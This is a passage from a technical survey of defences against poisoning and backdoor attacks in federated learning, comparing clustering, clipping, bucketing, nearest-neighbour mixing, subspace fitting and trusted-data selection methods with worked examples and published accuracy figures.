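If the server compares only the directions of updates, attackers gain nothing by scaling theirs up, but the server can miss an update that points in an ordinary direction and is far too long. In the near case, F and G point 14 degrees above the horizontal, between B at 0 degrees and D and E at 45 degrees, while C is the outlier at 90 degrees. Client A's update has zero length and therefore no direction, so the server has to leave it out of the comparison. The server then drops C, keeps B, D, E, F and G, and makes an error of 1.6. Cutting the longest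 link between the points themselves would have separated F and G from the benign clients and made no error.

*FLAME* (2021) gives two reasons against always forming two clusters. If a round has no attackers, the server still discards the smaller cluster and loses benign updates. If attackers plant two or more different backdoors at once, at least one backdoored model is likely to end up in the same cluster as the benign ones. In the paper's example, some attackers plant a backdoor while others send random models as decoys. K-means, which divides points into a fixed number of clusters, then puts all the poisoned models in the same cluster as benign ones.

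### One majority cluster and a set of outliers

FLAME, a defence proposed in 2021, looks for one large cluster and treats everything else as an outlier. It uses HDBSCAN, a variant of the density-based clustering algorithm DBSCAN. In DBSCAN, a point with enough neighbours within a fixed radius starts a cluster. The cluster absorbs those neighbours and keeps growing from any that have enough neighbours of their own. Points that no cluster reaches are noise. HDBSCAN instead sets the radius separately for each cluster, according to how dense the points are.

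Each round has five steps on the server.

1. It computes the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every two clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1. At most one cluster can be that large, so every client outside it is an outlier, and the server rejects it.
3. It takes the median length S of all n updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any accepted update longer than S to length S.
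4. It averages the accepted updates.
5. It adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new model, with standard deviation

σ = (S/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

ε and δ are the parameters of differential privacy, which limits how much any single input can affect an output. Smaller values require more noise and give stronger protection.

FLAME uses clustering to remove models that point in an unusual direction, clipping to shorten those that are unusually long, and noise meant to disable backdoors in models that resemble benign ones in both direction and length. It does not try to catch every attacker. The clipping limit is the median length, so attackers cannot push it outside the range of benign lengths as long as most clients are benign.

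Clipping alone helps in the near case. The median length is 2, so if all seven updates passed the clustering step, the server would shorten F and G from 4.12 to 2 and D from 2.83 to 2. The average would be (1.18, 0.77), with an error of 0.30 compared with 0.86 for the plain average. Part of the remaining error comes from clipping D, a benign client.

The number of accepted clients now varies between just over half and all of them. This still assumes a value for f, the largest that any rule can tolerate. The lower limit on κ also applies to adaptive rules. A rule with a finite κ against any minority among 25 clients must tolerate 12 attackers, so its κ is at least 12/13, or about 0.92, even in a round without attackers. An adaptive rule can do much better in rounds where the updates form clear clusters, but the lower limit on its worst case still holds.

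*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still selects the majority cluster using HDBSCAN and the 50% minimum, but first projects the models into fewer dimensions because distances become less informative in very high-dimensional spaces. Some malicious models may remain in the benign cluster, so the method tries to remove their backdoors after aggregation.

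### FLAC: treating the tighter group as the attackers

The 2025 conference paper *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, first splits clients into two groups the same way clustered federated learning does, but labels the groups differently. Its method, FLAC, assumes that attackers resemble each other more than benign clients do, because attackers share a goal while benign clients each fit their own data.

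The distance between two clients combines two cosine distances:

H_ij = β × (1 − cos(w_i, w_j)) + (1 − β) × (1 − cos(v_i, v_j))

The vector w_i holds client i's model parameters, with the output layer weighted more heavily (for example, by a factor of 1.5) because attackers have the most reason to change it. The vector v_i is the change in the client's model since an earlier round, and β is a number between 0 and 1.

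The server uses these distances in two searches. The coarse search builds a minimum spanning tree, cuts its longest link and marks the group with the smaller average internal distance as suspicious. The fine search runs DBSCAN with the radius set at the 60th percentile of all distances. If all clients fall into one cluster, the server concludes that there are no attackers. Otherwise it marks the group with the highest variance. The server then removes every client marked by either search, unless that would remove more than half the clients, in which case it ignores the clustering result.

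For the remaining clients, the server computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, adds three standard deviations to the mean, and uses the length of the resulting vector as a clipping limit. The clients train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter, because Yuan and colleagues found that losses vary less between clients under Adam than under ordinary gradient descent.

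The coarse search works in the near case, here with plain distances for simplicity. Cutting the longest link separates F and G from the rest, and the server removes them because the distance between them is zero.

The two searches catch partly different attackers. On one time-series dataset, the spanning tree found 170 malicious participations and DBSCAN found 165. Both found 122 of the same ones, so together they found 213. Across eight time-series datasets and 300 rounds, FLAC rejected more than 90% of the attackers. On CIFAR-10, a label-flipping attack lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 44.2%. FLAC restored it to 88.4%, while Krum reached 75.3%. Some results were much weaker, such as those on FaceAll, a time-series dataset, where accuracy was 56.7% with FLAC and 89.4% without an attack.

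When Yuan and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, average accuracy on the time-series datasets fell from 63.2% to 40.4% without the spanning tree, to 50.3% without DBSCAN and to 46.7% with ordinary gradient descent in place of Adam. Clipping added only 1.6 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the optimiser, which plays no part in choosing clients.

A more serious limitation is that the published comparisons score FLAC, a backdoor defence, by accuracy on ordinary test data. The *BackFed* experiments showed that a model can score well on such data and still contain a working backdoor, so these scores do not measure how often the backdoor survived.

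### EnCAgg: starting from a few trusted clients

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that most clients are benign. Instead, it assumes that the server knows at least two of the benign clients and at most half of them. Attackers may behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others.

In each round, the server projects the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It then sets the DBSCAN radius to the 20th percentile of the distances between the trusted clients' projected updates, so the radius adapts as the spread of the benign updates changes during training. The two clients whose distance sets the radius are the root clients.

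The server treats the cluster that contains the trusted root clients as benign. If DBSCAN labels both root clients as noise and finds several clusters, the server picks the cluster whose centre is closest to them on average. Members of the chosen cluster must also lie within three times the DBSCAN radius of at least one root client. Without this limit, attackers could arrange their updates in a chain, each within one radius of the next, and DBSCAN would include the whole chain in the benign cluster.

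DBSCAN may still label unusual benign clients as noise. To recover them, the server uses a small neural network to generate artificial points near the edge of the benign cluster, then runs DBSCAN again on the real and artificial points together. An artificial point can connect the cluster to a benign client slightly outside it. The server averages the original, full-length updates of the real clients in the resulting benign cluster.

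Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table shows accuracy in percent without an attack and under the Min-Max attack.

| Method | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 43.3 | 15.6 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 71.4 | 17.1 |
| DPFLA (K-means with two clusters) | 81.5 | 41.4 | 16.9 |
| FLGuardian (clustering by layer) | 81.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 |
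| FLTrust (trusted data on the server) | 80.6 | 53.4 | 19.0 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

With 10% malicious clients, EnCAgg barely outperforms FLGuardian, which needs no trusted clients. EnCAgg's advantage appears when most clients are malicious and every method that relies on a benign majority fails. On a news recommendation task under a different attack, EnCAgg's AUC (a ranking score where 50 is chance) fell only from 65.3 with 5% malicious clients to 62.3 with 80%.

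In the no-attack column, forcing a two-way split did little harm on these data. DPFLA always divides the clients into two groups and drops one, yet it lost only half a point compared with plain averaging. The size of that loss depends on how much the benign clients differ.

The comparison at 60% malicious clients omits an obvious baseline, averaging only the clients the server already knows are benign. In that setting, 12 of the 20 clients are malicious, and the server knows two to four of the eight benign ones. Their average would contain no malicious updates, so EnCAgg's benefit comes from the additional benign updates it includes, and the experiments do not isolate how much these help. Some of EnCAgg's components add little. On the news task with 10% malicious clients, removing the generator network lowered the score by about 0.1 points, and removing the projection lowered it by about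 0.7.

The projection can also hide an attack, because two updates can be close on the plane and far apart in the directions it discards. Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against an attacker who knows the rule and every benign update, stays near the benign cluster on the plane and puts the harmful change in the discarded directions. EnCAgg kept 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, where the other methods fell to between 70% and 76%. The attacker must keep the harmful change smaller than the variation in the two main directions, or it would become one of them. This limits the damage in a single round.

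### Which cluster is benign

Clustering doesn't show which clients are benign, so all these methods need a way to choose among their clusters. Sniper, clustered federated learning and FLAME use cluster size, FLAC relies mainly on tightness, and EnCAgg uses trusted clients.

Choosing the largest cluster fails when attackers outnumber benign clients in a round, which can happen through sampling even if attackers are a minority overall. It also fails when benign clients split into several clusters, because a coordinated minority can then form the largest one. Yu and colleagues therefore combine cluster size with a score based on each client's past rounds. With 25% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, their method lowered the attack success rate to 10.6% and kept 73.1% accuracy on the normal task.

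Rules that minimise a group's diameter or variance treat the tightest group as benign, while FLAC treats it as malicious. *Defending Federated Learning from Collaborative Poisoning Attacks* (Anastasiadis and Refanidis, 2025) also treats closeness as a sign of attack, so it considers cliques malicious, whereas Sniper considers them benign. Throughout training, the server counts how often each client is among another's closest neighbours, joins pairs with high counts and flags the resulting cliques as colluding attackers. Larger cliques need lower counts, since a large group is less likely to be similar by chance.

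They tested this with 30 clients, three to seven of them malicious, on stroke records and bank transactions. The method found 95% of the attackers, but 24% of the clients it flagged were benign, and 37% on the bank data. The server identifies the attackers only after the last round, so in this form the method does not keep their updates out of the model.

The assumption that attackers are more alike than benign clients fails when benign clients hold similar data. It also fails when attackers add different random noise to their copies of the malicious update. The noise partly cancels in the average, but the malicious change they share remains. FLAC's safeguard does not solve this. If 60% of the clients are benign and tightly grouped, and the attackers are scattered, the server marks the benign group as suspect, finds that it exceeds half the clients and skips the filtering. The attackers'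 updates are then clipped but not removed.

A trusted reference fails when the trusted clients are compromised or unrepresentative. If they all hold similar data, the distances between them are small, so EnCAgg sets a small radius and excludes benign clients whose data differ. A larger radius lets in more attackers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was stable when the radius came from the lowest 10% to 30% of the distances between trusted clients, but stealthy attacks became more effective above that range.

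Labeling the clusters doesn't help if they mix benign and malicious clients. In the inside case of the seven-client example, several links tie for the longest in the spanning tree, and cutting one of them puts A, C and E in one group and B, D, F and G in the other.

| How the server names the benign group | Group it keeps | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group | B, D, F, G | (2.25, 1) | 1.25 |
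| The looser group | A, C, E | (0.33, 1) | 0.67 |
| The group with trusted client A | A, C, E | (0.33, 1) | 0.67 |
| The group with trusted client B | B, D, F, G | (2.25, 1) | 1.25 |
| No selection, all seven clients | all | (1.43, 1) | 0.43 |

Every choice is worse than averaging all seven updates. Even the trusted client B leads the server to the wrong group because B, though benign, is closer to the attackers than to A.

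Mixed clusters also occur in real training. In *Resisting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Bidirectional Elections and Individual Perspective*, Qin, Chen and colleagues plotted 50 updates from one round of digit recognition with uneven data, in which the attackers had poisoned 30% of their training examples. The plot showed no visible boundary between benign and backdoored updates. They say clear boundaries usually appear only when the clients' data differ in simple ways or when attackers poison at least half of their examples.

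## When benign clients hold different data

Clustering fails when benign and malicious updates mix, often because benign clients hold different data. A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic train the same model on different patients, so their updates differ even if both follow the protocol. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) splits a benign update's distance from the benign average into two parts: sampling noise, which shrinks when a client uses more examples per step, and the difference between the client's data and everyone else's, which does not.

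### Rare data and the tightest group

In the earlier example of five clients that send 0 and two that send 1, a server that prepares for two attackers ignores the two clients that send 1, even if nobody attacks. If those two hold a rare class, the server drops them every round, and the model never learns that class. Sampling noise would instead make different clients outliers in different rounds, so the errors would partly cancel.

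Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested robust aggregation with 20 benign clients and no attackers. They split handwritten digits among the clients by class and made each class rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. With identically distributed data, all three stayed above 97%.

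Overall accuracy can hide a model's losses on individual classes. Bao and He gave each of 100 benign clients only a few digit classes and had the server prepare for 16 attackers, although there were none. Multi-Krum reached 89.3% accuracy, against 90.7% for plain averaging. For one digit, however, the share of images the model recognised fell by 20 percentage points.

The wider spread also helps attackers. Doubling the differences between benign clients doubles the bound on MDA's error. Malicious clients can then do harm even by sending exact copies of a benign update, which is called the mimic attack. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack with five malicious clients out of 25. On uneven data, Krum's accuracy fell to 37% and the geometric median's to 79%, while plain averaging kept 93%. Centred clipping, which shortens each update's difference from a reference point instead of dropping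 clients, kept 92%.

### Two explanations for the same points

Yi and colleagues use a small example to argue that no rule based on geometry alone can work in every case. The server prepares for five attackers and receives 11 updates, seven from benign clients and four from malicious ones. The malicious updates lie among the benign ones in a "sneak" attack and surround the benign ones in a "siege" attack. The two attacks can produce the same set of points, differing only in which points are malicious.

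Such a case is easy to build with one parameter. Two clients send −5, three send 0, four send 1 and two send 3. If the four clients that send 1 are the attackers, this is a sneak attack and the benign average is −0.57. If the four clients that send −5 or 3 are the attackers, it is a siege and the benign average is +0.57.

| Rule | Output | Error under sneak | Error under siege |
|---|---|---|---|
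| Plain average of all 11 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average of the six updates with the smallest variance | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0.10 |
| Drop the tightest five updates, average the other six | −0.67 | 0.10 | 1.24 |

The plain average lies on the line between the two possible benign averages. By the triangle inequality, any output closer to one of them than the plain average must be further from the other. This holds for every rule that uses only the points, even an exact search with unlimited computing time. A server that knew how widely benign updates normally spread could tell the two cases apart.

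In the inside case of the seven-client example, the plain average, (1.43, 1), likewise lies between the tightness rules' output, (2, 1), and the true benign average, (1, 1).

This argument does not make plain averaging a good defence. A siege can push the plain average arbitrarily far, while the spread of the benign updates limits the effect of a sneak attack, so most rules guard against sieges. But that limit is weak when clients' data differ a lot. Yi and colleagues therefore compute both a tightest-group average and its opposite, and let the clients vote between them. The votes add information that the geometry of the updates lacks.

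### A floor under the training error

The same ambiguity limits the whole training run, not only one round. Suppose each client has a target x_i for a single parameter θ, and its loss is ½(θ − x_i)². The target is 0 for n − f clients and a for the other f. The server cannot distinguish two cases:

- The n − f clients with target 0 are benign, and the attackers are pretending to have target a. The best θ is 0.
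- The f clients with target a are benign, and f of the clients with target 0 are attackers who follow the protocol exactly. The best θ is af/(n − f).

Every message in every round is the same in both cases, so the server's final θ is the same too. In at least one case it misses the best value by half the distance between them or more. G² bounds the variance of the benign clients' gradients, which in the second case equals a²f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Substituting this gives

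squared length of the benign gradient ≥ f/(4(n − 2f)) × G²

The floor is 0.014 G² with 100 clients and five attackers, and 0.5 G² with 35 clients and 14 attackers. More rounds, exact search and records of past behaviour do not remove the floor, because the attackers act consistently throughout.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues give a lower bound of order (f/n) × G² on the error of any algorithm. Gradient descent with a robust rule comes within a constant factor of this bound if the robustness coefficient κ is of order f/n. That factor can be large. For 100 clients and five attackers, the upper bound of 4κG² with MeanwO is 1.4 G², a hundred times the lower bound.

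The SMEA paper by Allouah and colleagues finds the same heterogeneity term when clients also add noise for privacy. Its lower bound has three terms, for privacy alone, privacy combined with robustness, and heterogeneity. Only the first two shrink as each client holds more data points.

The error floor depends on clients having different optimal models. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can still reach an exact optimum when heterogeneity is mild or the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every client's data. The benign gradients then all shrink near the optimum, so they differ less and attacks are harder to hide.

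### Client momentum

Some of the benign spread is avoidable, and the server or the clients can reduce it before selection. Client momentum reduces the part that comes from sampling noise. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_t = β × m_(t−1) + (1 − β) × g_t

Here g_t is the gradient in round t, and β is a number below 1, often 0.9. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model changes slowly, the variance of m_t approaches (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of g_t. For β = 0.9 this is 1/19, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 4.4.

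Momentum averages a client's gradients over rounds, which reduces noise but does not shrink a constant bias. If an attacker shifts a parameter by half a standard deviation in every round, the shift is hard to notice among raw gradients, but it is 2.2 standard deviations among momentums.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that some such use of the past is necessary even if all clients have identically distributed data. A rule that treats every round separately cannot link a client's small shifts over time. On some problems, its final loss therefore stays above the optimum by an amount proportional to

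(share of malicious clients) × (variance of the gradient noise) / μ

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The error remains after any number of rounds. The proof also shows why identities must be stable, since the same limit applies to every algorithm if a different set of clients can be malicious in each round.

Momentum does not correct for differences in data, because each client's running average settles around that client's own gradient. In the convergence bound from *Fixing by Mixing*, the noise terms vanish as training continues, but a term of 36κG² remains.

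Experiments show the same division. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious and using the ALIE attack. Momentum raised the accuracy of one median-based defence from 58% to 81% when data was evenly distributed. When data was very uneven, accuracy rose only from 12% to 16%, and random guessing would give 10%.

### Bucketing

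Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, mixes clients at random.

1. The server shuffles the n updates and divides them into buckets of s.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as Krum, to the bucket averages.

The bucket averages have 1/s of the variance of the original updates. Because the server reshuffles the clients in every round, a client with rare data is no longer a lone outlier each time. However, one malicious client corrupts its whole bucket, so the malicious share can grow by a factor of s.

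The bucket size therefore has to be at most δ_max/δ, where δ is the malicious share and δ_max is the largest share that the underlying rule tolerates. For Krum, δ_max is just under a quarter in their analysis. With 5% attackers, the server can use buckets of four. With 20%, it can only use buckets of one, which is the same as not bucketing. With a suitable bucket size, the squared error is of order δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two benign updates. Without bucketing, Krum's error is of order ρ² however few attackers there are.

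In the seven-client example, buckets of two give three pairs and one single client. F and G share a bucket in one shuffle out of seven on average. Otherwise, two of the four buckets contain a malicious client, and benign buckets are no longer a majority.

Bao and He observed this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Without attackers, adding buckets of two to Multi-Krum cut the largest loss on any one class from 9.4 to 4.2 percentage points. Under a strong sign-flipping attack by 15 malicious clients alongside 100 benign ones, the same change lowered accuracy from 55% to 24%.

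### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), from *Fixing by Mixing*, groups updates by distance instead of at random. The server replaces each update x_i with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including x_i itself, and passes the n averages to a robust rule. Because the groups overlap, the averages lie much closer together than the original updates.

In the near case of the seven-client example, A, C and E all become (1, 1), B becomes (1.8, 0.8) and D becomes (1.8, 1.2). The variance of the five benign updates falls from 1.6 to 0.17, but their average moves from (1, 1) to (1.32, 1) because B and D each have an attacker among their neighbours. Krum applied to the mixed updates returns (1, 1). In the inside case, even A and C each have an attacker among their five nearest updates.

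If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that NNM followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

This bound is of order f/n for any rule whose own κ is bounded, the same order as the floor. For 100 clients and five attackers, it reduces Krum's upper bound from 6.15 to 3.01. The formula would raise MeanwO's upper bound from 0.35 to 0.57, so the theorem gives no reason to add NNM there. Mixing needs the same table of distances as Krum or MeanwO, so the running time remains of order n² × d.

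Allouah and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and extremely uneven data across clients. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy, in percent, across five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
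| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These figures are the best accuracy at any point during training, so a model that collapsed later would still score well. NNM was not the best choice against every attack, since under sign flipping the geometric median reached 91% with bucketing and 86% with NNM.

### Fitting a plane instead of a point

Momentum, bucketing and NNM all use averaging to reduce the differences between benign clients. If those differences have a known form, the server can model them instead.

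BOBA, the method of Bao and He, assumes label skew, in which clients hold different proportions of each class but the examples within a class look alike everywhere. A client's expected gradient is then a weighted average of one gradient per class:

expected gradient of client i = p_i1 × γ_1 + … + p_ic × γ_c

The weight p_iz is the share of class z in client i's data, and γ_z is the gradient from class z alone. With c classes, all benign gradients lie near a flat shape with c corners and c − 1 dimensions. For ten digits, the shape has nine dimensions, while the gradients themselves may have millions.

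BOBA first looks for the flat (c − 1)-dimensional subspace closest to n − f of the updates. This generalises the smallest-variance rule, which looks for the single point closest to n − f updates. Solving this exactly again requires searching all groups. BOBA instead alternates between picking the n − f updates closest to the current subspace and refitting the subspace to them. On average this took three to five fits per round. In a test with 12 benign and three malicious clients, exhaustive search improved accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

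The server then projects all updates onto the subspace, which removes any malicious component outside it. To deal with malicious components inside the subspace, the server needs 20 to 30 labelled examples per class to compute the corner gradients. It then solves for each client's class shares and rejects clients with a strongly negative share, such as −80%, because a real dataset can't contain a negative share of a class. If this would leave fewer than n − f clients, the server keeps the n − f clients whose lowest share is highest.

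The table shows CIFAR-10 results with 100 benign clients. The attacks add 15 malicious ones.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Largest loss on one class, no attack | Lowest accuracy under three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.2 | – | 10.0 |
| Krum | 32.6 | 80.8 | 34.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 69.7 | 9.4 | 54.8 |
| Bucketing + Multi-Krum | 69.8 | 4.2 | 24.3 |
| BOBA | 69.6 | 2.6 | 68.2 |

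BOBA's error grows with the sampling noise and with the product of the actual share of attackers and the difference between clients' data. If there are no attackers, this product is zero even if the server was set to tolerate some, so BOBA avoids the persistent bias of the tightness rules.

The guarantee holds only if every set of n − 2f benign clients determines the whole shape, so at least f + 1 benign clients must hold examples of each class. If only three hospitals treat a rare disease and the server is configured to tolerate five attackers, the condition fails for the data that most needs protection. The label-skew assumption also excludes other kinds of heterogeneity, such as hospitals whose scanners produce different images of the same disease.

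### A shared representation with personal heads

The floor on training error applies when all clients use a single model. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* by having clients share only part of the model. The shared part, called the representation, turns an input into a list of features. Each client keeps its own "head", a final linear layer that turns the features into a prediction.

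In every round, each client fits its head to the current representation. It then uses fresh data to compute the gradient for the representation alone, and sends a momentum of these gradients to the server. The server combines the clients' momentums with a robust rule.

This works if one representation suits all benign clients, meaning that with it, each client's own head can fit that client's data up to random noise. At that representation, the benign gradients have no systematic component and differ only by noise. Toso and colleagues prove that the remaining errors shrink with more rounds or more data per client, and that heterogeneity adds no permanent error. The proof also assumes a starting representation close to the right one, exactly fitted heads, enough examples per client and a κ below a fixed threshold.

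They tested it with 50 benign and five malicious clients per round, using NNM followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, where each client held two of the ten classes, accuracy under the mimic attack rose from 46% with a single model to 89% with Krum. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split by writer, accuracy rose from 70% to 92%.

Robustness does not explain all of the CIFAR-10 gain. The tests used each client's local data, so a personal head had to distinguish only two classes, while the single model had to distinguish ten. Predicting exam scores in 139 schools gives a more conservative estimate of the gain, because every client had the same kind of task. Personal heads reduced the squared error in that test by 3.5% to 17.7%.

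### ProDiGy: closeness as evidence for and against

ProDiGy, the method of Ergisi and colleagues, needs no server data and keeps a single model. It combines two ideas that earlier methods used separately, that benign updates lie near each other and that colluding attackers lie suspiciously near each other. Each client k gets two scores:

closeness(k) = 1 / (sum of squared distances to the other updates, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f furthest)

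dissimilarity(k) = (standard deviation of the f updates nearest to x_k, counting x_k) / (length of their average)

Leaving out the f − 1 nearest updates stops colluding clients from raising each other's closeness scores. If f clients send identical updates, their dissimilarity scores fall to zero. The server multiplies each client's two scores, drops the f clients with the lowest products and averages the remaining updates, weighted by their products.

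In the inside case of the seven-client example, F and G are identical, so both score zero and the server drops them. The weighted average of the five benign clients has an error of about 0.2, depending on how the server breaks a tie, compared with 0.43 for plain averaging and 1.0 for exact tightness rules.

The attackers can avoid this by spreading out their updates. If F sends (2.5, 0.5) and G sends (2.5, 1.5), their average is unchanged, but B and D now have the lowest products, so the server drops these two benign clients and keeps both attackers. The error is still about 0.2, because F and G together have less than a quarter of the weight.

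Ergisi and colleagues compared ProDiGy with rules that use NNM. The table gives percent accuracy on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, with three malicious clients out of ten and no momentum.

| Method | No attack | ALIE | Sign flipping | Lowest under five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.3 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| NNM + Krum | 74.1 | 14.1 | 67.8 | 14.1 |
| NNM + trimmed mean | 77.0 | 10.3 | 69.3 | 10.3 |
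| NNM + centred clipping | 76.6 | 23.7 | 65.9 | 23.7 |
| ProDiGy | 74.7 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

ProDiGy's advantage is mostly under the ALIE attack, in which all attackers send the same vector. On FEMNIST with 30 malicious clients out of 100, ProDiGy kept 87.5% accuracy under ALIE, while no other method averaged more than 22.4%.

ProDiGy performs worst against sign flipping. Each attacker starts from its own data, so malicious updates differ from each other as much as benign ones do. In one round, Ergisi and colleagues found a malicious update that was closer to a benign update than another benign update was. With momentum, ProDiGy reached 46.7% accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.0% for plain averaging. Momentum also lowered ProDiGy's accuracy without an attack to 66.2%, compared with 77.0% for NNM with the trimmed mean.

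ProDiGy has no proven robustness coefficient, and it works best when the server's estimate of f is accurate. It can also treat benign clients as colluders. If f branches of one bank hold nearly identical data, their updates are almost the same, so their dissimilarity scores are close to zero and the server drops them.

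## Selecting with loss values, trusted data or votes

When two explanations fit the same set of updates, as in the sneak and siege attacks, no distance-based rule can determine which is right. The server needs other evidence, usually a model's loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. The server can compute losses on its own trusted data, ask clients to report theirs, or let clients test candidate models and vote.

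Attackers cannot change data that the server collected itself, but they can report false losses and votes. A malicious client can also follow the protocol on made-up data, and its updates, losses and votes will then look normal. Client reports therefore cannot remove the lower bound on the training error, though the server can still use them to detect cruder attacks.

### Ranking models by their loss on trusted data

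*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) assumes a trusted dataset on the server and at least one benign client per round. The server does not need to know f. Each round has four steps.

1. The server computes the loss of every client's model on the trusted data and sorts the models from lowest to highest loss.
2. It starts with the best single model.
3. It averages in the next model on the list and computes the trusted loss of the new average.
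4. If the loss fell, it keeps the new average and returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and uses the previous average.

With ten clients, this takes at most 19 loss computations, while a search of every possible group would take 1,023.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second method that also starts from the trusted losses. The server runs K-means with two clusters on the losses, placing the initial centres at the lowest and highest values, and averages the models in the low-loss cluster. Some systems instead turn the trusted loss into a Shapley score, which credits each client with its contribution to different groups of clients.

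The argument for both methods starts with the model that has the lowest trusted loss. Let δ be the largest gap between the trusted loss and the true loss over all models. The best model's trusted loss is at most the average trusted loss of the benign clients' models. Replacing the trusted loss with the true loss on each side costs at most δ each time:

true loss of the selected model ≤ average true loss of the benign clients' models + 2δ

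The bound does not depend on the malicious models, so it holds even when most clients are malicious. It also holds for FedGreed, because FedGreed's average never has a higher loss on the trusted data than the best single model. For the clustering method, the argument covers only the case where the low-loss cluster contains one model.

The FedGreed experiments used ten clients and 50 rounds, with attacks starting in round 10. Malicious clients train on wrong labels in the label-flipping attack and add random noise to their models in the noise attack. The table gives average percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack began.

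| Method | Label flipping, 5 malicious, mildly uneven data | Label flipping, 5 malicious, very uneven data | Noise, 5 malicious, mildly uneven data | Noise, 5 malicious, very uneven data | Label flipping, 8 malicious, mildly uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30.9 | 25.8 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Krum | 9.7 | 19.1 | 46.7 | 18.9 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 22.7 | 20.7 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 6.3 |
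| FedGreed | 61.6 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 10.1 | 52.5 |

Without an attack, FedGreed's accuracy on the mildly uneven data was about 65%, so it lost little when half the clients were malicious. On very uneven data, noise reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. On clothing images with only three noisy clients, FedGreed reached 19% accuracy, while Multi-Krum reached 80% without trusted data.

Kritharakis and colleagues attribute this failure to the individual models. A client with data from only a few classes trains a model that performs poorly across all ten, so its loss on the trusted data can be as high as a noisy model's. The bound does not rule out this failure, because it compares the result with individual benign models rather than with their average.

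The loss-clustering experiments used evenly distributed data, with five of ten clients malicious. Under label flipping, the method kept 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, while Multi-Krum fell to 49.8%. With half the clients malicious, the attackers could form a group as large and tight as the benign one. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum matched loss clustering under all three attacks, with 65.1% against 64.9% accuracy under label flipping. Trusted data therefore helped mainly where the distances between updates led the server to select the wrong clients.

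### When the trusted data does not match the clients' data

If the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the clients' data, δ shrinks as the server collects more of them; otherwise, δ stays large however many it collects.

Neither set of experiments tested this. Both took the trusted data from the benchmark's own test set, so it matched the overall distribution by construction. In the FedGreed experiments on CIFAR-10, the server held 5,000 images, as many as the average client. The comparison leaves out a natural baseline, which is a model that the server trains on those images alone.

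The inside case of the seven-client example shows the harm a mismatch causes. Suppose the trusted loss of a model is its squared distance from the point that best fits the trusted data. That point is the benign average, (1, 1), when the trusted data are representative, and (1.5, 1) when they are skewed.

| Method | Representative data: output | Error | Skewed data: output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
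| Trusted data alone | (1, 1) | 0 | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| FedGreed | (1, 1) | 0 | (1.75, 1) | 0.75 |
| Loss clustering | (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| Plain average of all seven | (1.43, 1) | 0.43 | (1.43, 1) | 0.43 |

With representative data, client E has a loss of 0 and both methods keep only E. This breaks the tie that made the tightness rules fail. With skewed data, the attackers F and G rank second and third, behind only the benign client E. FedGreed averages E with one attacker and then stops, because adding the other attacker would raise the loss. Loss clustering keeps both attackers and drops A and C, as the tightness rules do.

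The early stop also hurts FedGreed. The algorithm stops at the first increase in loss, although its description presents the output as the best of all the averages along the ranked list. Here the average of all seven models has a trusted loss of 0.005, compared with 0.06 for the pair FedGreed selects.

Trusted data can also miss damage completely. If the server has no examples of a rare disease, a model that can no longer detect the disease is not ranked lower for it. Similarly, a backdoored model has a low loss on ordinary trusted images. Neither paper tested backdoors.

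### Synthetic data instead of trusted data

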